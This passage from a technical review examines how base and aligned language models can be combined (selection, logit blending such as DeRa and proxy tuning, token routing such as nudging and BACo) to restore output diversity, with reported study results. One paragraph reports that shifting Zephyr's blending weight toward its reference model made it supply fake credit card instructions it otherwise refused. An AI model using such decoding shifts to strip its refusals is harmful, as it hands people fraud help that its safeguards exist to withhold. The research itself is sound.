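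| $n$ | Bound on divergence | Highest possible win rate | Minimum share of effective answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 4% |

Most of the possible gain in win rate comes by $n = 4$, but the guaranteed variety keeps falling as $n$ grows, which favors a small $n$. However, the shares count exact texts, and many texts can express the same idea. If the scores depend on fluency and not on which place a text names, selection can discard most of the texts and still preserve the mix of places.

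### How much variety survives in practice

Few experiments have directly measured how selection affects the variety of base-model text, and the most useful one concerns simulated people. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models write a human user's next message in a conversation. Base models mostly wrote realistic messages but had lapses. In a chat where the user had asked whether the assistant was ChatGPT 4, one base model continued with "How can we make you the me?"

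In the "tandem" method, a base model writes a pool of candidate messages, and an aligned model chooses one and must copy it exactly. In one version, the aligned model plans what the user would want to say next and then scores the candidates. In the other, it takes the first candidate that meets every item on a checklist, which is close to a plain threshold. The results list one score per pair of models, so they don't show which version keeps more variety.

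The table gives Vendi scores for eight messages per conversation, with Qwen3-14B-Base as the base model and Qwen3-14B as the aligned one. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real chatbot conversations, and MultiWOZ contains conversations in which people arrange restaurant visits, hotels and travel.

| Conversations | Base alone | Base writes, aligned selects | Aligned alone | Aligned writes and selects |
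|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 6.35 | 5.57 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| WildChat | 6.01 | 4.98 | 3.27 | not reported |
| LMSYS-Chat | 6.31 | 5.21 | 3.16 | 2.82 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.01 | 3.94 | 2.31 | 2.06 |

Kang and colleagues describe the Reddit result as "near-base diversity", which is a little generous. Selection lowered the base model's diversity score by 12% on Reddit and by 17 to 21% elsewhere. The selected messages still kept 60 to 74% of the base model's lead over the aligned model. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring, which inflates the score of any system that repeats itself.

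Selection also reduced the variety of the aligned model's messages by 7 to 11%, so the extra variety came entirely from the base model. Selection can't restore what is missing from the pool of samples. When Zhu and colleagues had an aligned model write 500 newsgroup messages, it missed 6 of the 20 subjects, while the base model missed only one.

Whether selection made the messages more realistic depended on the dataset and the base model. On Reddit, it lowered MAUVE, which measures closeness to human text, from 0.96 to 0.92. On the two chatbot collections, it changed MAUVE very little because the base model already scored above 0.95. On MultiWOZ, MAUVE fell from 0.71 to 0.40 with the Qwen base model but rose from 0.67 to 0.87 with a Mistral one. The Mistral messages also came closer to people's in how they ordered requests, information and thanks. Imitating users suits a base model because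 it requires little instruction following, so these results may not carry over to tasks that require more.

Variety across different prompts may be less at risk. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), choosing the better of two answers to each prompt left the variety of wording across the dataset about the same. But choosing between two answers is very mild selection, the measure doesn't capture differences in meaning, and the experiment wasn't designed to test base models.

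### When most drafts fail

The telecommunications pipeline in *Think Less, Label Better* gives an idea of how many base-model drafts survive a strict filter on a technical task. Its purpose is to produce questions and answers about fixing faults in mobile networks. It combines rewriting with selection, in four steps:

1. A search program finds three relevant passages in a library of troubleshooting documents, for one of 41 topics.
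2. Qwen3-14B-Base writes a question and an answer from those passages, with three expert-checked examples in its prompt.
3. The search program looks up three passages for the new question, and Qwen3-8B, an aligned model, uses them to rewrite the draft.
4. Qwen3-8B scores the result on whether the passages support the answer, whether they are enough to answer the question, whether they contain its technical terms, and whether the answer addresses the question. The pair must pass all four thresholds.

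The researchers compared this hybrid with a version that generated text using only the base model and another that used only Qwen3-8B. The base-only version is the closest to pure selection, because no aligned model contributed to the text before scoring. They repeated the comparison on TeleQuAD, a dataset of questions about mobile-network standards.

| | Base only | Aligned only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
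| Faults: pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Faults: pairs kept | 13 (3.4%) | 303 (76.9%) | 273 (33.6%) |
| Faults: average similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Standards: pairs kept | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| Standards: average similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

For network faults, selection alone yielded only about one usable question-answer pair per 30 drafts. Rewriting the drafts raised the pass rate tenfold but made the questions more alike. For the standards questions, the base model's drafts passed selection almost as often as the aligned model's and were much more varied. Rewriting more than doubled their pass rate without making the questions more alike. The results probably differ because troubleshooting answers require detailed steps in the right order, which base models often fail to produce.

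The similarity scores appear to cover all the generated questions, so they measure variety before filtering, and 13 surviving pairs would be too few to measure it afterwards. Qwen3-8B also graded its own writing in the aligned-only and hybrid versions, which may have inflated their survival rates. The base model has 14 billion parameters and the aligned one has 8 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

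### Do judges prefer familiar text?

Several studies suggest that models used as judges favour predictable or AI-written text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judge models gave higher ratings than people did to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model strongly favoured AI-written stories even though authorship was hidden, and its scores differed from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity. A selector with these biases would tend to pick the base-model samples that read most like an aligned model's.

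Judges are also less reliable when answers are similar in quality or when people disagree about them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings per answer for 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, and scores from reward models and judge models followed the average human rating less closely in both cases. Best-of-$n$ has to choose among answers of similar quality whenever a pool contains several good ones. If a reward model consistently scores some answers above others that people like equally, the set will narrow as it did in the Hawaii example.

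It is less clear that alignment training causes the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through their training stages and had each checkpoint compare pairs of short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable. But when asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point, though the uncertainty allows for an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The study used only ten prompts, and each pair contained stories from different training stages, so it can't fully separate a preference for predictability from a preference for a particular stage's writing.

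Some of a judge's preference for predictable text may also be justified. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality with Zephyr, but several didn't make logical sense. In a blind comparison, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Base-model samples include plenty of broken text, so a selector with this preference will sometimes be right.

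The same study found more obvious faults in trained judges. When asked which of two stories was "more creative", they became more sensitive to length and to which story came first. They also failed a basic test, preferring a real story to the same words in random order only 13 to 48% of the time, compared with 88% or more for the base models. Every judge passed this test when asked which story was "better". When using a small aligned model as a selector, it is sensible to ask for the better answer, show each pair in both orders and correct for length.

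Even a modest bias can build up if developers train a model on selected samples and then sample from it again. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this loop with simple probability distributions instead of language models. In each round, a biased filter favoured samples close to its own reference data. When new samples replaced the old data, the rarest group disappeared in two of three settings and almost disappeared in the third. Keeping the earlier data slowed the loss but didn't stop it.

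## How are the two models' next-token probabilities blended, and does it restore diversity?

Blending uses both models to generate the answer, whereas selection only accepts or rejects text the base model has already written. At each step, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the sampling program draws the token from a weighted combination of the two. Adjusting the weight lets a user move gradually from the aligned model's behaviour towards the base model's.

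### Averaging the probabilities or averaging the logits

Write $a(v)$ for the aligned model's probability for token $v$, $b(v)$ for the base model's, and $\lambda$ for the aligned model's weight, between 0 and 1. The arithmetic mixture averages the probabilities:

$$m(v) = \lambda\, a(v) + (1-\lambda)\, b(v)$$

The geometric mixture averages the logits, and softmax then turns the averages into probabilities. This is the same as multiplying powers of the two probabilities and rescaling:

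$$g(v) = \frac{a(v)^{\lambda}\, b(v)^{1-\lambda}}{\sum_u a(u)^{\lambda}\, b(u)^{1-\lambda}}$$

Suppose a story has reached the words "a girl called" and only four tokens can come next. Three are names, and the fourth, "of", would be nonsense. The table shows each model's probabilities and several ways of combining them. The last column is the effective number of choices.

| | Lily | Rosa | Ingrid | "of" | Entropy | Effective choices |
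|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Base model | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| Arithmetic, equal weights | 60% | 15.5% | 14% | 10.5% | 1.11 | 3.0 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 67.2% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 5.8% | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| Arithmetic, aligned weight 0.75 | 75% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| Aligned model at temperature 2 | 64.7% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% | 1.02 | 2.8 |

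At equal weights, the arithmetic mixture is more varied than the geometric mixture, but it produces the nonsense token "of" almost twice as often. It is fairer to compare them when they produce "of" equally often, which happens when the arithmetic mixture puts a weight of 0.75 on the aligned model and the geometric mixture keeps equal weights. The arithmetic mixture then has fewer effective choices (2.3 against 2.6), so the geometric mixture offers the better trade-off in this example.

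The order can change when alignment has almost eliminated a good token. If the aligned model gives a name a probability of 0.01% and the base model gives it 20%, arithmetic mixing with equal weights restores it to about 10%. Geometric mixing restores it to only about 0.5%, because a very low probability from either model sharply lowers the result. This filters out the base model's nonsense, but also ideas that only the base model is still likely to produce.

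The table also shows that blending can closely resemble a change of temperature. If the base model gave every token the same probability, $b(v)$ would cancel out of the formula, and the geometric mixture would be exactly the aligned model at temperature $1/\lambda$. The base model in the example is nearly flat, so equal mixing looks much like a temperature of 2. Blending improves on temperature only to the extent that the base model's probabilities are uneven. With a real vocabulary they usually are, because the base model gives nearly all of the many thousands of tokens a probability close to zero. Geometric mixing keeps those probabilities close to zero, whereas a higher temperature raises all of them.

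Small chances of nonsense add up over a long answer. If an answer contained 20 choices like this one, the aligned model would avoid nonsense in all of them 82% of the time, the equal geometric mixture 30% and the equal arithmetic mixture 11%.

Truncation is the usual remedy. Nucleus sampling, a common form, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If the program applies this rule to the aligned model before mixing, only Lily and Rosa remain, because their combined probability is 96%.

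| After truncation by the aligned model | Lily | Rosa | Entropy | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0.49 | 1.6 |

Rosa is now three times as likely as under the aligned model alone, and "of" can't occur. But Ingrid can't occur either, although it is a good name and the base model gives it a probability of 25%. Truncation by the aligned model removes unusual ideas along with errors, and the mixture can only redistribute probability among the remaining tokens.

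### Why the geometric mixture resembles weaker training

The geometric mixture also has a theoretical justification, which concerns the penalty for drifting from the reference model in preference training. The strength of this penalty, $\beta$, is hard to choose in advance, and trying several values normally means training several models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeRa, a method for approximating other penalty strengths with one trained model and its reference.

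The derivation starts from the first section's formula for the ideal result of training, with $r$ for the reward and $Z(x)$ for the number that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging gives the reward factor in terms of the two models:

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = Z(x)\, \frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

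Training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead would replace $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the same factor raised to the power $\lambda$. Substituting it into the first formula gives

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

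The factor $Z(x)^\lambda$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the rescaling, leaving the geometric mixture of the trained model and its reference. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to training with twice the penalty, and a weight of 0 gives the reference model. Weights above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

This result is exact only for whole answers, and only if training reached its ideal outcome. Rescaling over whole answers would require a sum over every possible text, so DeRa mixes the logits one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose both models begin an answer with "The" half the time and "A" half the time. After "The", they agree completely on the rest. After "A", the aligned model writes "cat" 90% of the time and "crow" 10%, while the base model does the reverse. With equal weights, mixing over whole answers produces an answer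 starting with "A" 37.5% of the time, while mixing token by token produces one 50% of the time.

| Answer | Mixed token by token | Mixed as whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| "The ..." | 50% | 62.5% |
| "A cat" | 25% | 18.75% |
| "A crow" | 25% | 18.75% |

The whole-answer mixture gives less probability to openings after which the two models disagree. Token-by-token blending omits this penalty because it draws the first word before the models disagree, then rescales the next-token probabilities to sum to one regardless of how much they disagree.

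Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the same effect in a real model. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the next-token probabilities to find completions that suited both. They then scored 200 completions by token-by-token multiplication and by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. The first method gave too much probability to vague phrases such as "a great guy", which start with words likely after either prompt. The second favoured names such as Carl Sagan. As a check, they also scored the completions under the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion scores, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

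This example combines two different prompts. A base model and its aligned version should disagree less often when given the same request. DeRa's tests suggest that the approximation is usually good enough. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained summarising models at several penalty strengths and compared them with mixtures meant to imitate them, using a judge model to evaluate summaries of 1,000 forum posts. The mixtures and the retrained models performed similarly, although on another measure their results diverged at weights above 1.

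Liu, Guo and colleagues also applied DeRa to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at a weight of 0 and refused at a weight of 1. At one-sixth, it opened with a disclaimer and then gave a general overview. At 10, the text began to lose coherence. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the score at a weight of 0.5 stayed close to its peak. They then retrained the model with the corresponding penalty, and it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. Moving fairly far back towards the reference model therefore reduced quality only slightly.

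The DeRa experiments did not measure diversity, and they used the model after supervised fine-tuning as the reference, not the base model. DeRa in this form can therefore undo preference training but not supervised fine-tuning. How much diversity that would restore depends on the model. In measurements by Karouzos and colleagues, the Instruct version of Olmo 3 lost much of its diversity between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, so DeRa would have a good deal to recover. The Think version ended training with as much diversity as it had after supervised fine-tuning, so returning to that stage would recover nothing on average.

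Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a pretrained model could also serve as the reference. The formula still gives a smooth path between the two models, but changing $\lambda$ is no longer equivalent to training with a different $\beta$, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good examples, not to maximise a reward under a penalty.

Researchers have since applied the idea to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) works out the geometric mixture for each step and comes close to the image scores of models retrained with other penalties.

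### Borrowing the effect of alignment from smaller models

DeRa needs an aligned version of the model one wants to use. Proxy tuning manages without it by borrowing the effect of alignment from a smaller pair of models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take the logits of a large base model and add the difference between the logits of a small aligned model and a small base model:

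$$P(v) = \text{softmax}\left(s_{\text{large base}} + s_{\text{small aligned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\right)(v)$$

This multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small aligned model's probability to the small base model's. If alignment made a token five times as likely in the small model, it becomes five times as likely in the large one, before rescaling.

They tested the method on Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter pair to steer a base model with 70 billion parameters.

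| | Large base model | Proxy-tuned | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the large base model and its aligned version across five measures, but much less in mathematics. A small base model and its aligned version can evidently be used to give a large base model most of an assistant's manner.

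To make the effect adjustable, one can multiply the difference by a factor $\alpha$:

$$s_{\text{large base}} + \alpha\left(s_{\text{small aligned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the output comes from the large base model alone, and at $\alpha = 1$ the full difference applies. Smaller values preserve more of the base model's behaviour. Liu, Han and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The share of truthful answers rose steadily with $\alpha$, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a higher $\alpha$ makes the model decline to answer more often. A user who wants varied answers might also prefer a value below 1, since a set of refusals has little variety.

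That remains a guess, because Liu, Han and colleagues built the method for quality and tested it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so gives the same answer every time. They also measured where the steering had the most effect. In mathematics, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, which sets out the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct. On TruthfulQA, the words it promoted most were typical of an assistant's style, such as "Here" and "Additionally". Alignment thus seems to have the most effect where there is more than one reasonable way to continue, and a smaller $\alpha$ would be most likely to change the variety of the answers there.

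Scaled proxy tuning reduces to DeRa's geometric mixture, $\alpha\, s_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{base}}$, if its "small" models are the large model's own aligned and base versions. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 exaggerate what alignment changed. The contrastive method that Ichinose and colleagues used to write training responses corresponds to very large $\alpha$, where only the difference between the two models matters.

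Proxy tuning requires all three models to share a vocabulary because it adds their logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, a unit smaller than most tokens. The paper used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to steer Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different developer. The combination outperformed both the Llama base model alone and the small aligned model. A base model with no aligned version of its own could therefore still be blended with others.

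### Conformative decoding: a direct test on stories

Peeperkorn and colleagues, whose measurements of diversity at each training stage appeared in the first section, designed a form of blending specifically to restore variety. They call it conformative decoding, because it makes the aligned model conform more closely to its base model. At each step, the program does the following:

1. The aligned model computes its next-token probabilities.
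2. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that covers at least 95% of the aligned model's probability.
3. For those tokens only, the program averages the two models' logits.
4. Softmax turns the averages into probabilities, and the program draws a token.

This is the truncated geometric mixture from the example with the girl's name. Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried mixing before truncation, which increased diversity more but often produced poor text.

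They tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2. As in their earlier measurements, they generated 50 stories for each of 53 prompts, with a different human opening for every story. They compared nucleus sampling from the aligned model with and without blending at equal weights.

Three of their measures compare the stories written for one prompt: the Vendi score for wording, the Vendi score for meaning, and truncated entropy, which reflects how widely the stories' embedding vectors spread out. Other measures compare all the generated stories with all the human ones.

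| Measure | Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo, OLMo 2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording for one prompt | Higher | Lower |
| Variety of meaning for one prompt (Vendi score and truncated entropy) | Higher | No significant gain |
| MAUVE and recall, all prompts together | Higher | Higher |
| Precision, all prompts together | About the same or slightly higher | About the same or slightly higher |

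Precision here is the share of generated stories that fall within the range of the human ones, so the stories did not become less realistic as they became more varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the improvements as significant but modest. A small gain can be statistically significant if it is consistent across the 53 prompts, and the p-values (under 0.001) show that the gain is real but don't measure its size.

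They think Llama 3.1 benefited least because it had lost the least diversity in alignment, so there was less to restore. That is plausible, but one exception among five models is weak evidence. If they are right, blending helps most when the aligned model is much less diverse than its base model.

The experiment's design may also have kept the gains small. Yang and colleagues found that alignment can narrow a model most sharply at the start of an answer, but here people had already written the opening of every story. These openings also differed from each other, so the baseline stories were more varied than 50 answers to the same request would be.

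Truncation would seriously limit conformative decoding if the text did not start with a human-written opening. When the aligned model gives one token a probability of 95% or more, nucleus sampling leaves only that token, and the base model has no influence. This will often happen in the first few words of an ordinary chat answer, so the method is weakest where alignment has removed the most variety. A looser threshold would help, and Peeperkorn and colleagues expect it to increase diversity but somewhat reduce quality.

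The weight needs care as well. Peeperkorn and colleagues call it $\gamma$ and write the combination as

$$\gamma \log P_{\text{aligned}}(v) + (1-\gamma) \log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

The paper states that a higher $\gamma$ would increase diversity, but in its equation a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the *aligned* model, which should reduce diversity. The text and the equation can't both be right. This doesn't affect the published results, because $\gamma$ was 0.5 throughout, but anyone adjusting the method would need to check the code to see which model $\gamma$ weights.

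No human readers judged the stories, and the only baseline was the aligned model at the same settings. Blending improved on that baseline, but it is a weak one. Peeperkorn and colleagues did not compare blending with truncated sampling at a somewhat higher temperature, which would also have made the less likely tokens more common.

### Why logit ensembles did badly in a wider comparison

Wang and colleagues compared blending with many alternatives when testing their own method, BACo, which switches between the two models word by word. One baseline was a "logit ensemble" that merges the next-token distributions of Llama-3-8B and its aligned version before sampling.

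The evaluation used ten answers per prompt from each method, scored on 22 combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure. For each combination, the best trade-offs form a frontier, made up of the results that no other result matched or beat on both measures. Each method's share is the portion of this frontier it supplied, so a method with a share of 10% offers the best available trade-off over a tenth of the range.

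On NoveltyBench, the logit ensemble's share was 0.0% for variety of both wording and meaning, so whenever a user might have chosen it, some other method offered more variety, better quality or both. A much cruder combination, which took half its answers from the base model and half from the aligned one, had a share of 3.6%. Averaged over three datasets, the better of these two ensembles had a share of 1.5%.

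This is strong evidence that this version of blending isn't the best choice, but the ensemble may still have restored diversity. A method can improve on the aligned model in every respect and still contribute no points to the frontier if another method improves on it further. The ensemble was compared with methods that included seven versions of BACo. The result is therefore compatible with the modest gains from conformative decoding, which was compared only with the plain aligned model.

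The set-up may also have put the ensemble at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues varied their own method's control setting to trace a curve of trade-offs, but they list no curve for the ensemble, which suggests that they tested it at a single setting. Their description of the experiment doesn't give the mixing weight. A single setting can still reach the frontier, as the half-and-half set of answers did, but it is less likely to than a range of settings.

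There is another reason to doubt that mixing is at fault. Suppose a program tosses a coin before every token and takes the token from the base model or the aligned model accordingly. The chance of drawing token $v$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, b(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, a(v)$$

which is exactly the equal arithmetic mixture. Wang and colleagues included a random switch of this kind among their versions of BACo, and it supplied 9.5% of the frontier on the same dataset, though mostly through variety in wording. It differed from plain arithmetic mixing in a few practical rules. The aligned model always wrote the first token, the program could switch models only between words, and an answer could end only where ending was the aligned model's most likely choice.

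Those rules and the range of settings may account for much of the difference between 0.0% and 9.5%. Each rule addresses a weakness of blending. An unsuitable first token can send the whole answer in the wrong direction, pieces from two models may not combine into a real word, and a small probability of stopping at each step will eventually cut an answer short. Measuring how much the rules and settings matter would require adding the same rules to a logit ensemble and testing it at several weights.

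### Blending and related methods in 2026

Recent work has refined the technique, mostly for purposes other than variety. Chan and colleagues compared a family of averages that includes the arithmetic and geometric mixtures. One type, which includes the geometric mixture, concentrates probability on text that all the models could produce, while the other, which includes the arithmetic mixture, spreads it over text that at least one of them could produce. In experiments with different prompts and different model families, the first type consistently outperformed the arithmetic mixture.

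Those experiments measured accuracy, for which agreement between models is a good sign. Agreement is a less reliable guide for story ideas, where the most interesting candidates may be ones only the base model would produce. The result supports the geometric mixture for protecting quality, but doesn't show which average gives the better trade-off between quality and diversity.

Chan and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the error of token-by-token mixing. Their program generates many partial answers in parallel and keeps a running weight for each, which corrects for how far its probability has drifted from that of the whole-answer mixture. From time to time it drops answers with low weights and copies those with high ones. With enough partial answers, the result approaches the whole-answer mixture. However, the copying can reduce diversity, because answers from the same run may share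 long stretches of text. Drawing each answer from a separate run would avoid this but multiply the computation.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses logit mixing to give a model under test a hint on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acts as a teacher that has the solution in its prompt, and the weight on its logits sets the strength of the hint. Although the purpose is different, the set-up solves some practical problems that also arise in blending a base model with an aligned one:

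- Each model gets a prompt in its own format. The model under test sees five worked examples, and the teacher sees a chat. A base model could likewise work from examples while the aligned model reads an instruction.
- The models use different tokens to end an answer, so the program treats the two as one and mixes their logits. It discards all other special tokens.
- The models run on separate devices and send only their 16 largest logits at each step, because sending more slows generation down. The program mixes over every token that appears on either list.

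A token that is missing from one list receives the smallest logit on that list. Its true logit can't be higher than this, so the shortcut tends to exaggerate the probability of tokens that only one model favours. It also excludes tokens that are on neither list. These effects probably don't matter much for mathematics at a temperature of 0.4. But in creative writing, where a hundred names might suit a character, a limit of 16 tokens per model could remove much of the variety that blending is meant to restore.

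The two models can also be combined before generation, by mixing their weights instead of their predictions. Liu, Guo and colleagues averaged the weights of Zephyr and its reference model, which worked, but not as well as averaging the logits. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) suspected that alignment causes the loss of diversity mainly in some of the model's layers. Their method resets only a range of layers in the aligned model to the base model's weights.

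To choose the range of layers, they used a simple task in which the model must produce a random character that meets a given condition. Because the valid answers are known, they could measure how much variety each choice of layers restores and how many errors it introduces. They then tested the resulting models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on creative writing, open-ended questions and multi-step reasoning. Diversity rose consistently and substantially, while quality remained high. The result is a single model of the original size, which makes it a serious alternative to blending. Blending still has the practical advantage that its weight can change from one request to the next without rebuilding the model.

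## How do two models share one answer word by word?

In token-level routing, a router picks one model to write each word. Picking at random is equivalent to an arithmetic blend of the two models' word probabilities, so routing improves on that blend only if it assigns each word to the model better suited to write it. Which model is better suited depends on where the two differ.

### Where the two models agree

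In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the aligned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and partial answer, and looked up how it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

The aligned model's top token was also the base model's top token 77.7% of the time, and it was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. In a 100-token answer, the two models' first choices would therefore differ at about 22 positions, and at about 8 of those the base model would have been unlikely to produce the aligned model's token. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

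The words that shifted most between the base and aligned models were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember", or part of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The models mostly agreed on facts. In one answer, they agreed on the key word "Chihuahua" and on details of the dog's weight and length. The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

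Lin and colleagues see this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, an earlier proposal that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and alignment mainly teaches it an assistant's style. They add that the base model could write the Chihuahua answer fluently by itself once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

The test compares rankings and ignores probabilities, so it can miss large differences in diversity between two models that agree on almost every first choice. In the last section's example of the girl's name, both models ranked "Lily" first, so the test would count the position as unchanged, even though the base model had more effective choices (4 against 1.5).

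The finding may also apply less well to models trained to reason. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the test on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, after supervised fine-tuning and after GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO changed the base model's predictions much less than fine-tuning did. But some of the words that training promoted were closely tied to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions, so they weren't only stylistic.

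### Nudging: the aligned model fills in where the base model is uncertain

Base and aligned models agree on most tokens, which suggests that a base model might need an aligned model's help only occasionally. To find a way to tell when, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their aligned versions on 200 examples each of mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and open-ended requests. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three.

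The base model's top probability predicted these positions well. For Llama-2 on mathematics, the two models' first choices differed over 90% of the time when the base model's top probability was below 0.1. Over 80% of alignment-related positions had a top probability below 0.5, though only 11% of all positions did.

This still leaves many false alarms. If 5 to 8% of all positions are alignment-related, as in the data from Lin and colleagues, then only about half of the positions below the threshold are alignment-related. At the others, the base model spreads out its probability but still ranks the aligned model's choice near the top.

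Nudging uses the threshold to let a small aligned model guide a large base model:

1. The base model writes, always taking its most likely token, until its top probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The aligned model reads the request and the text so far, and writes up to 16 tokens of continuation.
3. If the continuation reaches the end of the answer, the program keeps all of it and stops.
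4. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes.

Fei and colleagues found that inserting whole words worked better than inserting tokens. When the aligned model contributed the token "Sure", the base model tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, the base version of Llama-2-70B immediately answered 21. With nudging, a 13-billion-parameter aligned model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's". The base model then worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

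The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The large model has 7 to 14 times as many parameters as the small aligned model, which also does the nudging.

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

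In most cases, the aligned model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. The base models' low scores somewhat exaggerate the benefit of nudging, because those models received an instruction with no examples, and part of the gain probably comes just from getting them to answer in the expected form. But the combination also beat the small aligned model by 9 to 15 points, so the large base model was contributing ability of its own. Scores improved a lot with a larger base model but only a little with a larger aligned one.

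Nudging also scored about 5 to 10 points higher on a smaller sample than two methods from the previous section, proxy tuning and an ensemble that averaged the two models' five most likely tokens. On open-ended requests, however, the Llama-2 base model did slightly better on its own with three well-styled examples in its prompt, scoring 4.39 out of 5 compared with 4.24 for nudging.

Fei and colleagues designed nudging for quality. Like the proxy-tuning experiments, theirs used greedy decoding, so there was no diversity to measure.

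### BACo: the base model writes the uncertain words

BACo, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses the same uncertainty in the opposite way. The *base* model writes the next word where its top probability is low, and the aligned model writes the rest. The reasoning is that low confidence often means several continuations are plausible, so answers can naturally diverge there.

With $a$ and $b$ for the aligned and base models' probabilities, as in the previous section, the next token follows

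$$P(v) = w\, b(v) + (1-w)\, a(v), \qquad w \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is like the arithmetic mixture, except that the weight is always 0 or 1 and the router sets it for each word. "Ingrid", which conformative decoding ruled out, would have its full 25% chance if the router chose the base model for the girl's name. But the nonsense word "of" would also have its full 20% chance, because BACo does not check the base model's choice against the aligned model's probabilities. The quality of BACo's output therefore depends on the router choosing the base model in the right places.

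The program generates an answer as follows:

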